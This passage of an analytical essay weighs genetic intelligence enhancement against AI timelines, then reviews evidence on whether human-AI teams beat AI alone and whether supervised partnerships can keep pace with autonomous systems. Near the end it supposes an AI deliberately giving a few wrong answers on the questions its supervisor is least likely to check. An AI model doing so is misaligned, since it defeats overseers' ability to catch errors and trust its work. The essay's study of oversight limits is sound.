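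Nucleus published a stronger predictor in September 2026. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the predictor explained about 19 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability within families, in a test on roughly 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. The correlation is the square root of that share, or about 0.44, which raises the gain to about 8 points. Nucleus projects a gain of 7.2 points, which implies a spread among siblings of about 10.7 points instead of 12. The company also gives a figure of 14.3 points for the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. That overstates the gain from selection, because parents who didn't select would get an average embryo.

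Most couples could expect less. According to *Superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement, a typical IVF cycle produces about five embryos, for which Nucleus's figures imply a gain of about 5.4 points. Some embryos also fail to implant or are miscarried. Gwern's *Embryo selection* modelled these losses for two groups of real patients and, using the much weaker predictors of 2016, estimated gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points.

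At a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two siblings will have the higher IQ only about 64 per cent of the time (½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation). In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes professional organisations calling the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and a divide among scientists. The estimated gains come from models, since nobody has yet measured the adult IQs of children selected this way.

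Selecting from more embryos helps little. The best of a thousand would be about 17 points above average. To gain 105 points in one step, a couple would need roughly 10⁸⁹ embryos, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The formula would stop applying long before that.

### Selecting again and again

Much larger genetic gains are possible in principle because even the most gifted people lack many of the helpful variants. Suppose that IQ depended only on 10,000 variants of equal effect, and that everyone had an even chance of inheriting the helpful version of each. People would have 5,000 helpful versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone seven standard deviations above the mean would have only 5,350. Such a person would almost never be born by chance, but a method that could collect an extra 350 helpful versions in one genome would produce one.

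Iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed in 2013, would collect gene variants linked to higher intelligence over several generations of embryos in a laboratory. Technicians would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. No child would be born until the last round, so a generation might take months instead of decades.

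In *Meiosis is all you need*, metacelsus proposes leaving out the intermediate embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. Technicians would trigger it in cultured cells, keep the cells with the best polygenic scores, fuse them in pairs and repeat. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could move the score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000, if someone first finds a way to make the cells complete meiosis and keep growing.

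The score only partly predicts IQ, so he counts each standard deviation of score as a third of a standard deviation of IQ, which gives a gain of about 50 points. A correlation of 0.44 would give about 65. Either gain would be extraordinary, but both are below 105 points. Parents whose children would average 130 without selection could make up much of the difference.

Chromosome selection would assemble a genome from the best whole chromosomes of several cells or donors. This is now a little closer to being possible. In *High fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination*, Petris and colleagues (2025) transferred a human chromosome into another cell, altered it there, and used it to replace the matching chromosome in human cells with little genetic damage.

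### Editing, and the problem of making a baby

Genome editing changes DNA directly, usually with molecules such as CRISPR that cut or chemically alter it at a chosen point. Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (2025) estimates that nearly every known variant changes IQ by less than half a point, so a gain of 105 points would take more than 210 successful edits. Editing can add helpful variants that neither parent carries. But geneticists often can't tell which of about five neighbouring variants causes an effect, and harmful mutations build up as cells are grown through repeated rounds of editing. Anomaly, of the embryo-testing company Herasight, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

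Repeated selection and large-scale editing both produce a cell with the desired genome. Benson-Tilsen considers turning that cell into a healthy baby the main obstacle. DNA carries chemical marks that affect which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry different sets of these marks, and a foetus needs both sets, but an engineered stem cell has neither. When researchers cloned Dolly the sheep, they put the DNA of 277 udder cells into eggs. Only 29 of the eggs developed far enough to transfer into ewes, and one became a lamb, a success rate that would be unethical to accept in people.

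The most direct solution is to grow eggs or sperm from stem cells with the marks set correctly. Researchers have produced apparently healthy, fertile mice from eggs made this way. Human eggs probably acquire their marks during a long period of growth that nobody has reproduced in a laboratory. Benson-Tilsen, who says he is not a biologist, thinks this could become possible sooner than people expect.

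He also expects that raising IQ too far would cause severe physiological problems, though he doesn't know exactly where they would begin. Part of the reason is what he calls Algernon's law: if evolution could easily have made a change to the brain and didn't, the change probably doesn't improve reproductive success overall. He replies that people can now tolerate drawbacks that their ancestors couldn't, such as a brain that needs more food. That makes some gain plausible, but it gives little reason to think that a gain of 105 points would be safe.

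### Changing adult brains

Adults can consent to enhancement and wouldn't need twenty years to grow up. Scientists might edit helpful variants into their brain cells, but many of the relevant genes act mainly during development, and the edits would reach only some of the cells. Benson-Tilsen therefore optimistically caps the gain at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. A person already four standard deviations above the mean, about one in 30,000, might then just reach Benson-Tilsen's target. But such a person might gain less, because they probably have many of the helpful variants already.

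He also considers drugs that would return an adult brain to a childlike state of learning, but says he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. Surgeons might one day implant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons, if anyone learns to grow good ones and get them to connect properly. He is more interested in linking distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, to each other than in linking a brain to a computer. He thinks linking parts of one brain would need over a million connections to make a major difference, but existing implants provide fewer than 10,000.

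Enhancing adults might not be faster overall. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen points out that geneticists can learn which genes matter from the many people who already exist, but to learn whether a treatment raises an adult's intelligence, researchers have to treat someone and wait months or years for new ways of thinking to develop. He expects a long series of such experiments to take decades, unless someone funds a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

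### Would more intelligence make the world safer?

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen gives a three-step argument that enhancement would reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one. He concludes that more intelligence would probably reduce the risk, though he says the argument is not a proof. The argument is a version of the reversal test, which Bostrom helped devise as a check on people's preference for things as they are.

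The first step is the weakest. A less intelligent humanity would be worse at alignment, but it might also be unable to build AGI or nuclear weapons, so it is far from obvious that extinction would be more likely.

Benson-Tilsen himself offers an answer to the second step. Laws, schools and social norms have adapted to people with roughly today's abilities, so it would not have to be a coincidence if the present level were unusually safe. A society might eventually adapt to much more intelligent people, but a rapid change could weaken its control over dangerous technology in the meantime.

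His better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can injure a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, he thinks that a destructive AGI is much easier to build than a beneficial one, and that there may be no second attempt. Extra intelligence would then matter most for the outcomes people want. But the argument doesn't show that people with more intelligence would use it to produce those outcomes.

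### Enhanced people might build AGI sooner

*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists ways that enhancement could increase the risk. Benson-Tilsen doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him "real pause". The most serious is that highly intelligent people would speed up what he calls Blue research more than Red research, because it depends more on difficult ideas. Red research means large, expensive training runs based on ideas that already work. Blue research looks for new ideas, often needs only ordinary computers, and would be harder for governments to detect and regulate.

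Regulation would not speed up as much as capabilities research, because it depends on explaining the danger, negotiating and giving people time to change their minds, and most of the people involved would be unenhanced. Alignment research might also gain less, because its experiments give poorer feedback and it requires patience and humility as well as problem-solving ability. Even an equal boost to alignment and capabilities research would not help alignment catch up.

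This is a particular problem for the plan to stop AI first. Benson-Tilsen hopes that governments can ban Red research but thinks they probably can't ban Blue research. Enhanced people might therefore speed up Blue research, which the ban wouldn't cover.

One of his replies, in part 1, is that more intelligent researchers would see the danger sooner and stop. If many obviously brilliant people refused to build AGI, others would also find building it harder to justify. A commenter on part 2 doubted this, estimating that about 11 million people had IQs above 145 and that almost none of them were working on the risk from AI. Another commenter thought that estimate much too high, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number. If intelligence strongly inclined people to work on AI risk, the effect should already be visible among the most intelligent people alive.

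He also argues that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a hard problem that needs more intelligence to solve. That may be true, but one could say the same about any harm that intelligent people cause, so it isn't evidence that enhancing them would be safe.

### Would they still want what other people want?

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced humans would be much easier to trust than AI because they would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" and want only a modest enhancement, enough for people to work out how to build a safe superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves. Another risk is value drift, a gradual or sudden change in what someone cares about. Benson-Tilsen worries about it much less in enhanced people than in a brain copied onto a computer, because an enhanced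 person still has a human childhood and a brain that has to fit inside a skull.

This is an advantage over merging with AI, since there is no separate component to align. But shared biology doesn't guarantee shared interests, as Hughes's remarks about billionaires showed. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would be fairly safe if he also gained an adult's self-control, but a disaster otherwise. Geneticists can measure IQ much more easily than wisdom, so they might produce the same imbalance. Parents who choose a controversial technology might also be unusually willing to ignore warnings, and might raise their children to do the same. Teachers and regulators could find it hard to tell when people far cleverer than themselves were mistaken or lying.

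Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people might try to seize power. They think the problem is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. These conditions suit enhanced adults, but nobody can observe altruism in an embryo, and a child with an engineered genome doesn't become more intelligent in small, supervised steps. An institution could select the most trustworthy people once they grew up, but the others would be just as capable.

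Benson-Tilsen's version assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone rather than limited to a small, selected team, because restricting it would be morally fraught and probably impractical. Wide access would make it harder for one group to dominate, and would let a moral majority keep pace with people who misused their abilities. It would also mean that nobody could keep enhanced people out of AI research.

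### The wait for the children to grow up

A child enhanced today would not be a working researcher for about 20 to 25 years, and the methods that could produce large gains don't exist yet. One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that spending $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five or ten years. Another commenter guessed that a gain of only 20 to 30 IQ points would take about fifty years. Even on the faster estimate, the first enhanced researchers would start work in the early 2050s, far later than many current forecasts for AGI.

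Benson-Tilsen concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. He doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will come that soon, partly because he thinks current AI largely copies human knowledge and is still poor at producing good new concepts. The leading AI companies, however, believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to *Pacing the Frontier*.

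He also argues that enhancement is worth speeding up even if it will probably come too late. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does, and that speeding up enhancement would let enhanced people make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. The risk that AGI arrives first would fall by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year, it would still fall by about one point.

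The calculation is correct, but it also shows that the plan is unlikely to work in time. The chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is about 13 per cent in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. If AGI had a 30 per cent chance of arriving each year, the figure would be less than one in a million. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people would be certain to succeed.

The stronger reply is to delay AGI, which Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares all support. Benson-Tilsen asks, "We pause, and then what?" A pause only postpones the underlying problem if researchers do nothing to solve it, so he wants work on enhancement to begin now. This is a good reason to prepare, but the pause would have to last at least a generation, plus however long the new researchers needed. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for help building tools to slow automated AI development,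 a much smaller request than a ban lasting into the 2050s.

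## Do people working with AI outperform AI working alone?

Genetic enhancement could supply new researchers in the 2050s at the earliest, so any partnership that matters before then will involve people much as they are now, working with the AI systems that exist. People usually do better with a good AI system than without one, but a harder test is whether the pair does better than the AI alone. If it doesn't, the person, judged on performance alone, adds only delay and expense, and Vinge's point about competition applies.

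Complementarity means that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Simple arithmetic shows why this is harder to achieve than it sounds.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no questions. The person is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI 90 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the person gets wrong than on the others. Both are right on 72 per cent of the questions (0.8 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1). They disagree on the other 26 per cent, with the AI right on 18 per cent of all questions and the person right on 8 per cent.

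Anything the pair gains has to come from that 26 per cent. If they always go with the AI, they score 90 per cent and the person has made no difference. If they toss a coin, they settle half the disagreements correctly and score 85 per cent (72 + 13), which beats the person but not the AI. To beat the AI, they have to pick the right answer in more than 18 out of every 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. In general, if the person's accuracy is h and the AI's is a, and the AI is at least as accurate, the pair has to settle more than this share of its disagreements correctly:

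a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

The bar rises as the AI improves and the person stays at 80 per cent:

| AI alone | They disagree on | Share of disagreements to settle correctly | Best possible score for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | more than 50% | 96% |
| 90% | 26% | more than 69% | 98% |
| 98% | 21% | more than 92% | 99.6% |
| 99.9% | 20% | more than 99.6% | 99.98% |

When the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, the person knows as much as before but is right in only about one in thirteen of their disagreements. The person can still help, but only with some indication of which disagreements those are.

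Real human-AI pairs often have less room to improve on the AI than the table suggests, because their errors overlap. Language models learn from what people write, including their misconceptions, and a person who reads the AI's answer before thinking may repeat its mistake. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and the person would correctly answer only half of the questions it gets wrong, instead of 80 per cent. The best possible score falls from 98 to 95 per cent. When exactly one of them is right, the pair would have to choose that answer more than 75 per cent of the time to beat the AI alone, up from 69 per cent.

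Numerical forecasts are easier to combine, because the pair can average them without deciding who is right. Suppose a sales forecaster's estimates have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 20 units and the AI's have one of 10, and the errors are again independent. A plain average has a typical error of about 11, which is worse than the AI's. Giving the AI's estimate four-fifths of the weight reduces the error to about 9, so including the weaker forecaster helps a little. That benefit disappears once the correlation between their errors reaches 10/20, or 0.5. If the AI's typical error fell to 2, a correlation of only 0.1 would eliminate it.

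### What happened in chess

Advocates of human-AI teams have long pointed to chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Because both players had computers, the match didn't test whether a human-AI team plays better than a computer alone.

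Better evidence comes from a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and computers could enter. Kasparov's 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, reports that teams of people and machines beat the strongest computers playing alone, and that Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, was no match for a strong player with an ordinary laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who ran three computers at once. Kasparov thought their method of questioning the machines and comparing the results had mattered more to their win than strength at chess.

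Eight years after a machine beat the best human chess player, people could still improve on the machines' play. Engines of that period calculated tactics superbly but misjudged some slow, strategic positions. An experienced player could learn to recognise those positions, which gave the team a clue about when to overrule the engine.

Later engines lost most of these recognisable weaknesses, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled a leading engine was usually making a mistake. The change is hard to date. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days to think, nearly all games now end in draws, so the results would seldom show a human contribution even if there were one.

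The history suggests that people working with AI can outperform AI alone, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of tournaments with self-selected entrants, and luck matters a good deal in a short tournament. The amateurs also had three computers. To measure what the amateurs themselves added, the organisers would have needed to enter the same programs on the same machines without them.

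### A hundred experiments

Experiments with such a control exist for many other tasks. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, reported 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

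The pairs did much better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two partners working alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On score alone, it would have been better on average to use just that partner. This is a demanding standard because it assumes that somebody already knows which partner is better, but a company that uses an AI every day can find out.

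People and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

One experiment used the same design for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and the two together 69 per cent. If the errors on the reviews were independent, people settled about 60 per cent of their disagreements with the AI correctly, but they needed to settle 69 per cent correctly to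 match the AI working alone.

The results also depended on the kind of task. When participants chose among fixed options, the pair did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19. Tong treats this pattern as an established "performance paradox". The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically solid, but the gain on creative tasks is less certain. It is based on 34 comparisons, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero.

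Vaccaro and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the contrast. Making a picture takes an idea and then a lot of routine detail, so each partner can do the part that suits it. On a decision task, both partners usually do the whole job, and then somebody has to choose between two complete answers, as in the arithmetic above. Only three of the experiments assigned each partner separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to show whether dividing the task this way helps.

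Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference. This raises doubts about the co-regulation that Gutoreva and colleagues propose, which relies partly on such signals. People may need better signals, or training to use them.

### Generative AI has not changed the pattern

Most of the AI in those experiments was older software that classified or predicted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. Their AI agents find and read papers, extract the figures, and update the analysis as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026, the agents had drawn 1,955 comparisons from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

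People with generative AI outperformed people without it by 0.53, but the human-AI pairs fell short of the better partner working alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall looks bigger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap, and it shrinks to 0.20 when the researchers leave out eight experiments with unusual results. It is safer to conclude that a much more capable kind of AI has not made it normal for pairs to outperform the better partner alone.

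Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI by itself. In the other 397, we can't tell whether the person helped the AI or hindered it. A reported gain from "human-AI collaboration" often means only that people did better with AI than without it. Papers also had to pass peer review before they were included, which takes time, so the systems in the analysis are probably much weaker than those of late 2026.

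The automation could also have introduced errors. A second AI, from a different company, rechecked the figures for 30 papers and found no mistakes in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers also ran equally small checks themselves, which they treat as a sanity check.

The most useful hint is that pairs in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task did better against both people alone and the better partner alone. But the evidence for the comparison with the better partner was only moderately strong (p = 0.031), and the researchers tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so some would look significant by chance. Experimenters may also divide the work mainly on tasks that divide easily.

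Gutoreva and colleagues cite studies in which a well-designed division of labour beats full automation, "given the degree of human-AI complementarity present in the task". This advantage depends mainly on the person having something the AI lacks, which good design can use but can't create.

### Doctors and their software

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

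The doctors with GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, even though it outperformed them when it worked alone. Part of the reason may be how they prompted it, since the researchers wrote the prompts when the model worked alone. Training doctors to use these systems could close some of the gap, but closing it completely would only help them perform as well as the model alone.

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* of a newer system, MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

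Those figures compare doctors with the AI but don't measure how well the two would do together. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough estimate, assuming their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the AI about 90 per cent of the time on the hard cases and about 82 per cent on the emergency cases. A doctor who always knew when to overrule MAI-DxO could raise the score to about 89 per cent on either set, a large gain for patients. Overruling it at every disagreement would lower the score to the doctor's own.

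A simulated case also removes one of the doctor's advantages, because all the information is in the file and the AI can ask for any of it. A doctor seeing a real patient may notice that he can't get out of the chair without help, even though he insists he is fine. Advantages like this come from information the AI doesn't have, so a better model doesn't automatically remove them, though a camera in the consulting room might.

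### A proof with a guide

Mathematics offers the closest look at what the strongest AI systems do with and without people. Most human-AI pairs fail because they can't reliably tell which partner is right when they disagree. Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person's bad ideas then only waste time, while an occasional good idea that the AI would have missed makes the pair stronger. If people can't help in mathematics, they will struggle to help in any other work that depends on the same kind of ability.

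The zeta function encodes the distribution of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. Claude had already worked on the hypothesis in the summer of 2026. According to Scientific American, it tried 650 ideas that failed, with 60 copies of itself vetting the approaches. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeros that obey it to 67.2 per cent. The mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from any of those approaches to proving the hypothesis.

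The hypothesis was proved three months later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's account. Alpöge had been trying to combine two different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he guided Claude to the place in the real problem where the same combination might work. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed that the chain should be √X links long for a weighted count of the primes up to X, which means a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

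In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have done this alone, and that an exceptional mathematician drove the whole process. He is right that Alpöge did much more than type in a request. By Alpöge's account, he found the direction and Claude went further along it than he could have.

But a person can take part in a success without being necessary to it. The other attempts on the hypothesis allow a crude comparison. The summer's work, which apparently involved much lighter guidance, fell short. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician, has a separate 940-page manuscript that he says is far from ready. Only the close partnership succeeded, but more than the partnership changed between August and November. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with OpenAI's announcement of a related result,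 which Claude did not have in the summer, and Anthropic may have been using a stronger model by then. Nobody has tested that model working alone from the same starting point.

The case shows a limit of the meta-analyses, which include only tasks that a person and an AI can each attempt alone, because they compare those two scores with the pair's. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some tasks may be possible only for the pair. The Riemann hypothesis may have been such a task in November 2026, which would make it an example of the strongest kind of complementarity.

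### An algorithm without one

A few weeks earlier, a Claude model had solved another famous problem, 3-SAT, without human guidance. The problem starts with a list of conditions. Each condition specifies true or false for three statements and is met if at least one of the three is as specified. The task is to find out whether all the conditions can be met at once. With n statements, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Computer scientists had long known methods faster than trying every combination, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method's running time would still grow exponentially with n. Researchers had assumed this hypothesis in many results about the difficulty of other problems.

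Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis with a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. The method also counts the solutions. An internal research model found the core algorithm with "no human input" on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens, perhaps ten million words. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a Lean proof. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time.

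A discovery of this importance therefore did not require a person in October, whatever Alpöge contributed in November. Marcus could reply that both results come from fields where a computer can check the answer, and that business and biology have nothing like Lean. This limits how far anyone should generalise from mathematics, but it is less reassuring for people who hope for a lasting human role, because being able to check answers also makes a human partner most likely to help.

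Two successes don't show how often models fail when they work alone, or how often human guidance would have prevented those failures. Published breakthroughs are a selected sample, as the 650 failed ideas from the summer show. Still, people can no longer assume that a frontier model needs their guidance to complete a hard proof.

### Where a person still adds something

On present evidence, a person improves the answer when they are still better at the task than the AI, as with the birds, or when they know something that nobody has told the AI. Working together may also help with creative work, though this is less certain than advocates claim. It may help with large projects that people can divide into parts, if the person does at least one part better than the AI. At the frontier of mathematics, a first-rate specialist with an unusual idea may still have been decisive in November. On decision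 tasks where the AI is clearly stronger and has the same information, most people who intervene make the result worse.

All this concerns contributing to an answer, which is a different job from choosing the question. The paper on the summer's result names Claude (2026) as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. According to the paper, Jarred Sumner "posed the problem and guided the investigation", while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and "take responsibility for its communication". Someone could do Sumner's job, or Furman and Alpöge's, well without contributing to the proof itself.

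Both of the autumn's breakthroughs concerned questions that people had already chosen. Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, and computer scientists have worked on 3-SAT since the early 1970s. But picking a field's most famous open problem takes little judgement, and AI has begun to help choose questions too. Anthropic describes the summer's theorem as an unintended by-product of the original request. Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

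Somebody also has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, sets out the five theorems as they stand in Lean and explains why they are the right ones. The same page reports machine checks of all 175,187 files, which Rubinstein ran with Claude's help. Rubinstein also wrote a 265-page working guide to the proof with three AI systems, though the guide still leaves thirteen of its steps unproved in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge released the proof before mastering all the mathematics around it. People are now working with AI to understand a proof that machines have already checked.

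For safety, choosing the goal matters more than a few extra points of accuracy. Diagnosing an illness better than a person does not entitle an AI to decide how much pain a patient should accept for an extra month of life. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that outperforming a person working alone is a sensible standard for human-AI teams when the AI's values don't match people's. If nobody can trust an AI to work unsupervised, the relevant result is the teams' large gains over unaided people rather than the AI's solo score.

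The supervisor, however, has the same problem. If an AI is right on 98 per cent of 1,000 questions and the supervisor is right on 80 per cent, with independent errors, the AI makes 20 mistakes. The supervisor would catch 16 of them, but only by also objecting to 196 correct answers. Colleagues would soon learn to ignore the objections, and the supervisor might too. An AI that deliberately gave a few wrong answers would be even harder to catch, because it could choose the questions on which the supervisor was least likely to notice.

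A person can stay responsible whatever the scores are, because responsibility depends on whom others can question, sue or dismiss. A hospital can require a doctor to sign every diagnosis MAI-DxO makes. But if the doctor improves the results only by almost never overruling it, the signature shows whom to blame and does little to protect the patient. That doctor would resemble the operators of semi-automatic systems, whose work Licklider didn't count as symbiosis.

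## Could human-AI partnerships keep pace with autonomous systems?

If a doctor has to sign every diagnosis, the AI has to wait for the doctor. A competitor could run the same AI without the doctor and get many more diagnoses in the same time.

### The slowest step

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. It also applies to a person and an AI who share a job:

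S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that the AI speeds up, s is how many times faster it does that share, and S is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

If a person needs 100 hours to write a report, and an AI does 90 per cent of the work a hundred times faster, the AI's share takes 0.9 hours and the person's takes ten. The pair finishes in 10.9 hours, so the speedup, S, is about 9.2. A faster AI would hardly help, because the person's ten hours would remain even if the AI's share took no time, so S can never exceed ten. The same AI writing the whole report would finish in one hour, a speedup of 100.

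A pair could keep up with an autonomous AI by giving the person less of the work, but it would lose the tight coupling that advocates of symbiosis wanted. If an AI a hundred times faster than a person needs one hour for a task, and the pair is to take no more than twice as long, the person can work for only about one of the pair's two hours. If the AI were a thousand times faster than a person, the person would have about six minutes, enough to read some 1,400 words.

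One person can also work with several AI systems at once and never have to wait for them. But if each report still needs ten hours of that person's attention, they can finish only four in a forty-hour week, however fast the AI is. A company can usually rent more computers sooner than it can train more experts.

Software developers may already have run into this limit. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an Ars Technica story from October about a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review "absorbed" the gain. For now, review keeps people in the process, but losing the gain gives managers a reason to cut back on review.

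### When being right makes up for being slow

A slower human-AI pair can still finish sooner than an AI alone if its attempts succeed more often. Suppose a quick test shows whether an attempt has worked, and a failed attempt loses only time. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the average number of attempts needed is 1/q. An attempt takes the AI one hour and the pair 10.9 hours, so they need 1/q and 10.9/q hours on average, each with its own q. The pair therefore finishes sooner on average only if it is about 11 times as likely to succeed on each attempt.

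Human-AI partnerships often cannot keep pace with an autonomous system. An AI that succeeds once in five tries needs five hours on average, while a human-AI pair needs 10.9 hours even if it never fails. Once the AI's success rate passes about 9 per cent, no partnership with these timings can finish sooner on average.

The calculation assumes that each new try has an independent chance of success. The 650 failed ideas from the summer's work on the Riemann hypothesis show that even hundreds of tries can be too few, and an AI that lacks a necessary idea may fail the same way every time. In that case, it is worth waiting for a person who can supply the idea, however long that takes.

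It also assumes that attempts are quick to check, which is true of Lean proofs and programs with good tests but not much else. If somebody has to spend ten hours checking each attempt, the AI's attempts take 11 hours and the pair's take 20.9, so the pair needs to succeed only 1.9 times as often as the AI to keep pace. If nobody can detect the errors, retrying is useless because nobody knows which attempt to keep. For example, eleven plans for reorganising a school may all look sensible, and choosing the one the AI proposes most often doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

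Errors that people cannot undo change the result even more. Suppose the AI controls part of a power grid and does a job correctly 99 per cent of the time, while the pair manages 99.9 per cent, and each failure takes 10,000 hours to repair. Including expected repairs, the job takes the AI alone 101 hours (1 + 0.01 × 10,000) and the pair about 21 (10.9 + 0.001 × 10,000). The pair is much the better choice if the person prevents nine failures in ten, which is doubtful when the AI is clearly the stronger partner. Delay can also be impossible to undo, for example when the grid is under attack.

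### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will remove people from most decision-making. It disputes Holden Karnofsky's view that even a very capable AI could stop at giving advice, because in most software programmers can separate working out an action from carrying it out. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He called this a tool, as opposed to an agent, which would carry out the best action itself.

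Gwern gives an economic reason to doubt that human-AI partnerships could keep pace. People would rather be taken to their destination than given good directions to it. Where speed matters, removing the person also brings the largest gain. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the rest can at most double its speed. Profitable trading firms therefore keep few people in the loop, and when a program goes wrong, as one did at Knight Capital, losses can mount before anyone understands why.

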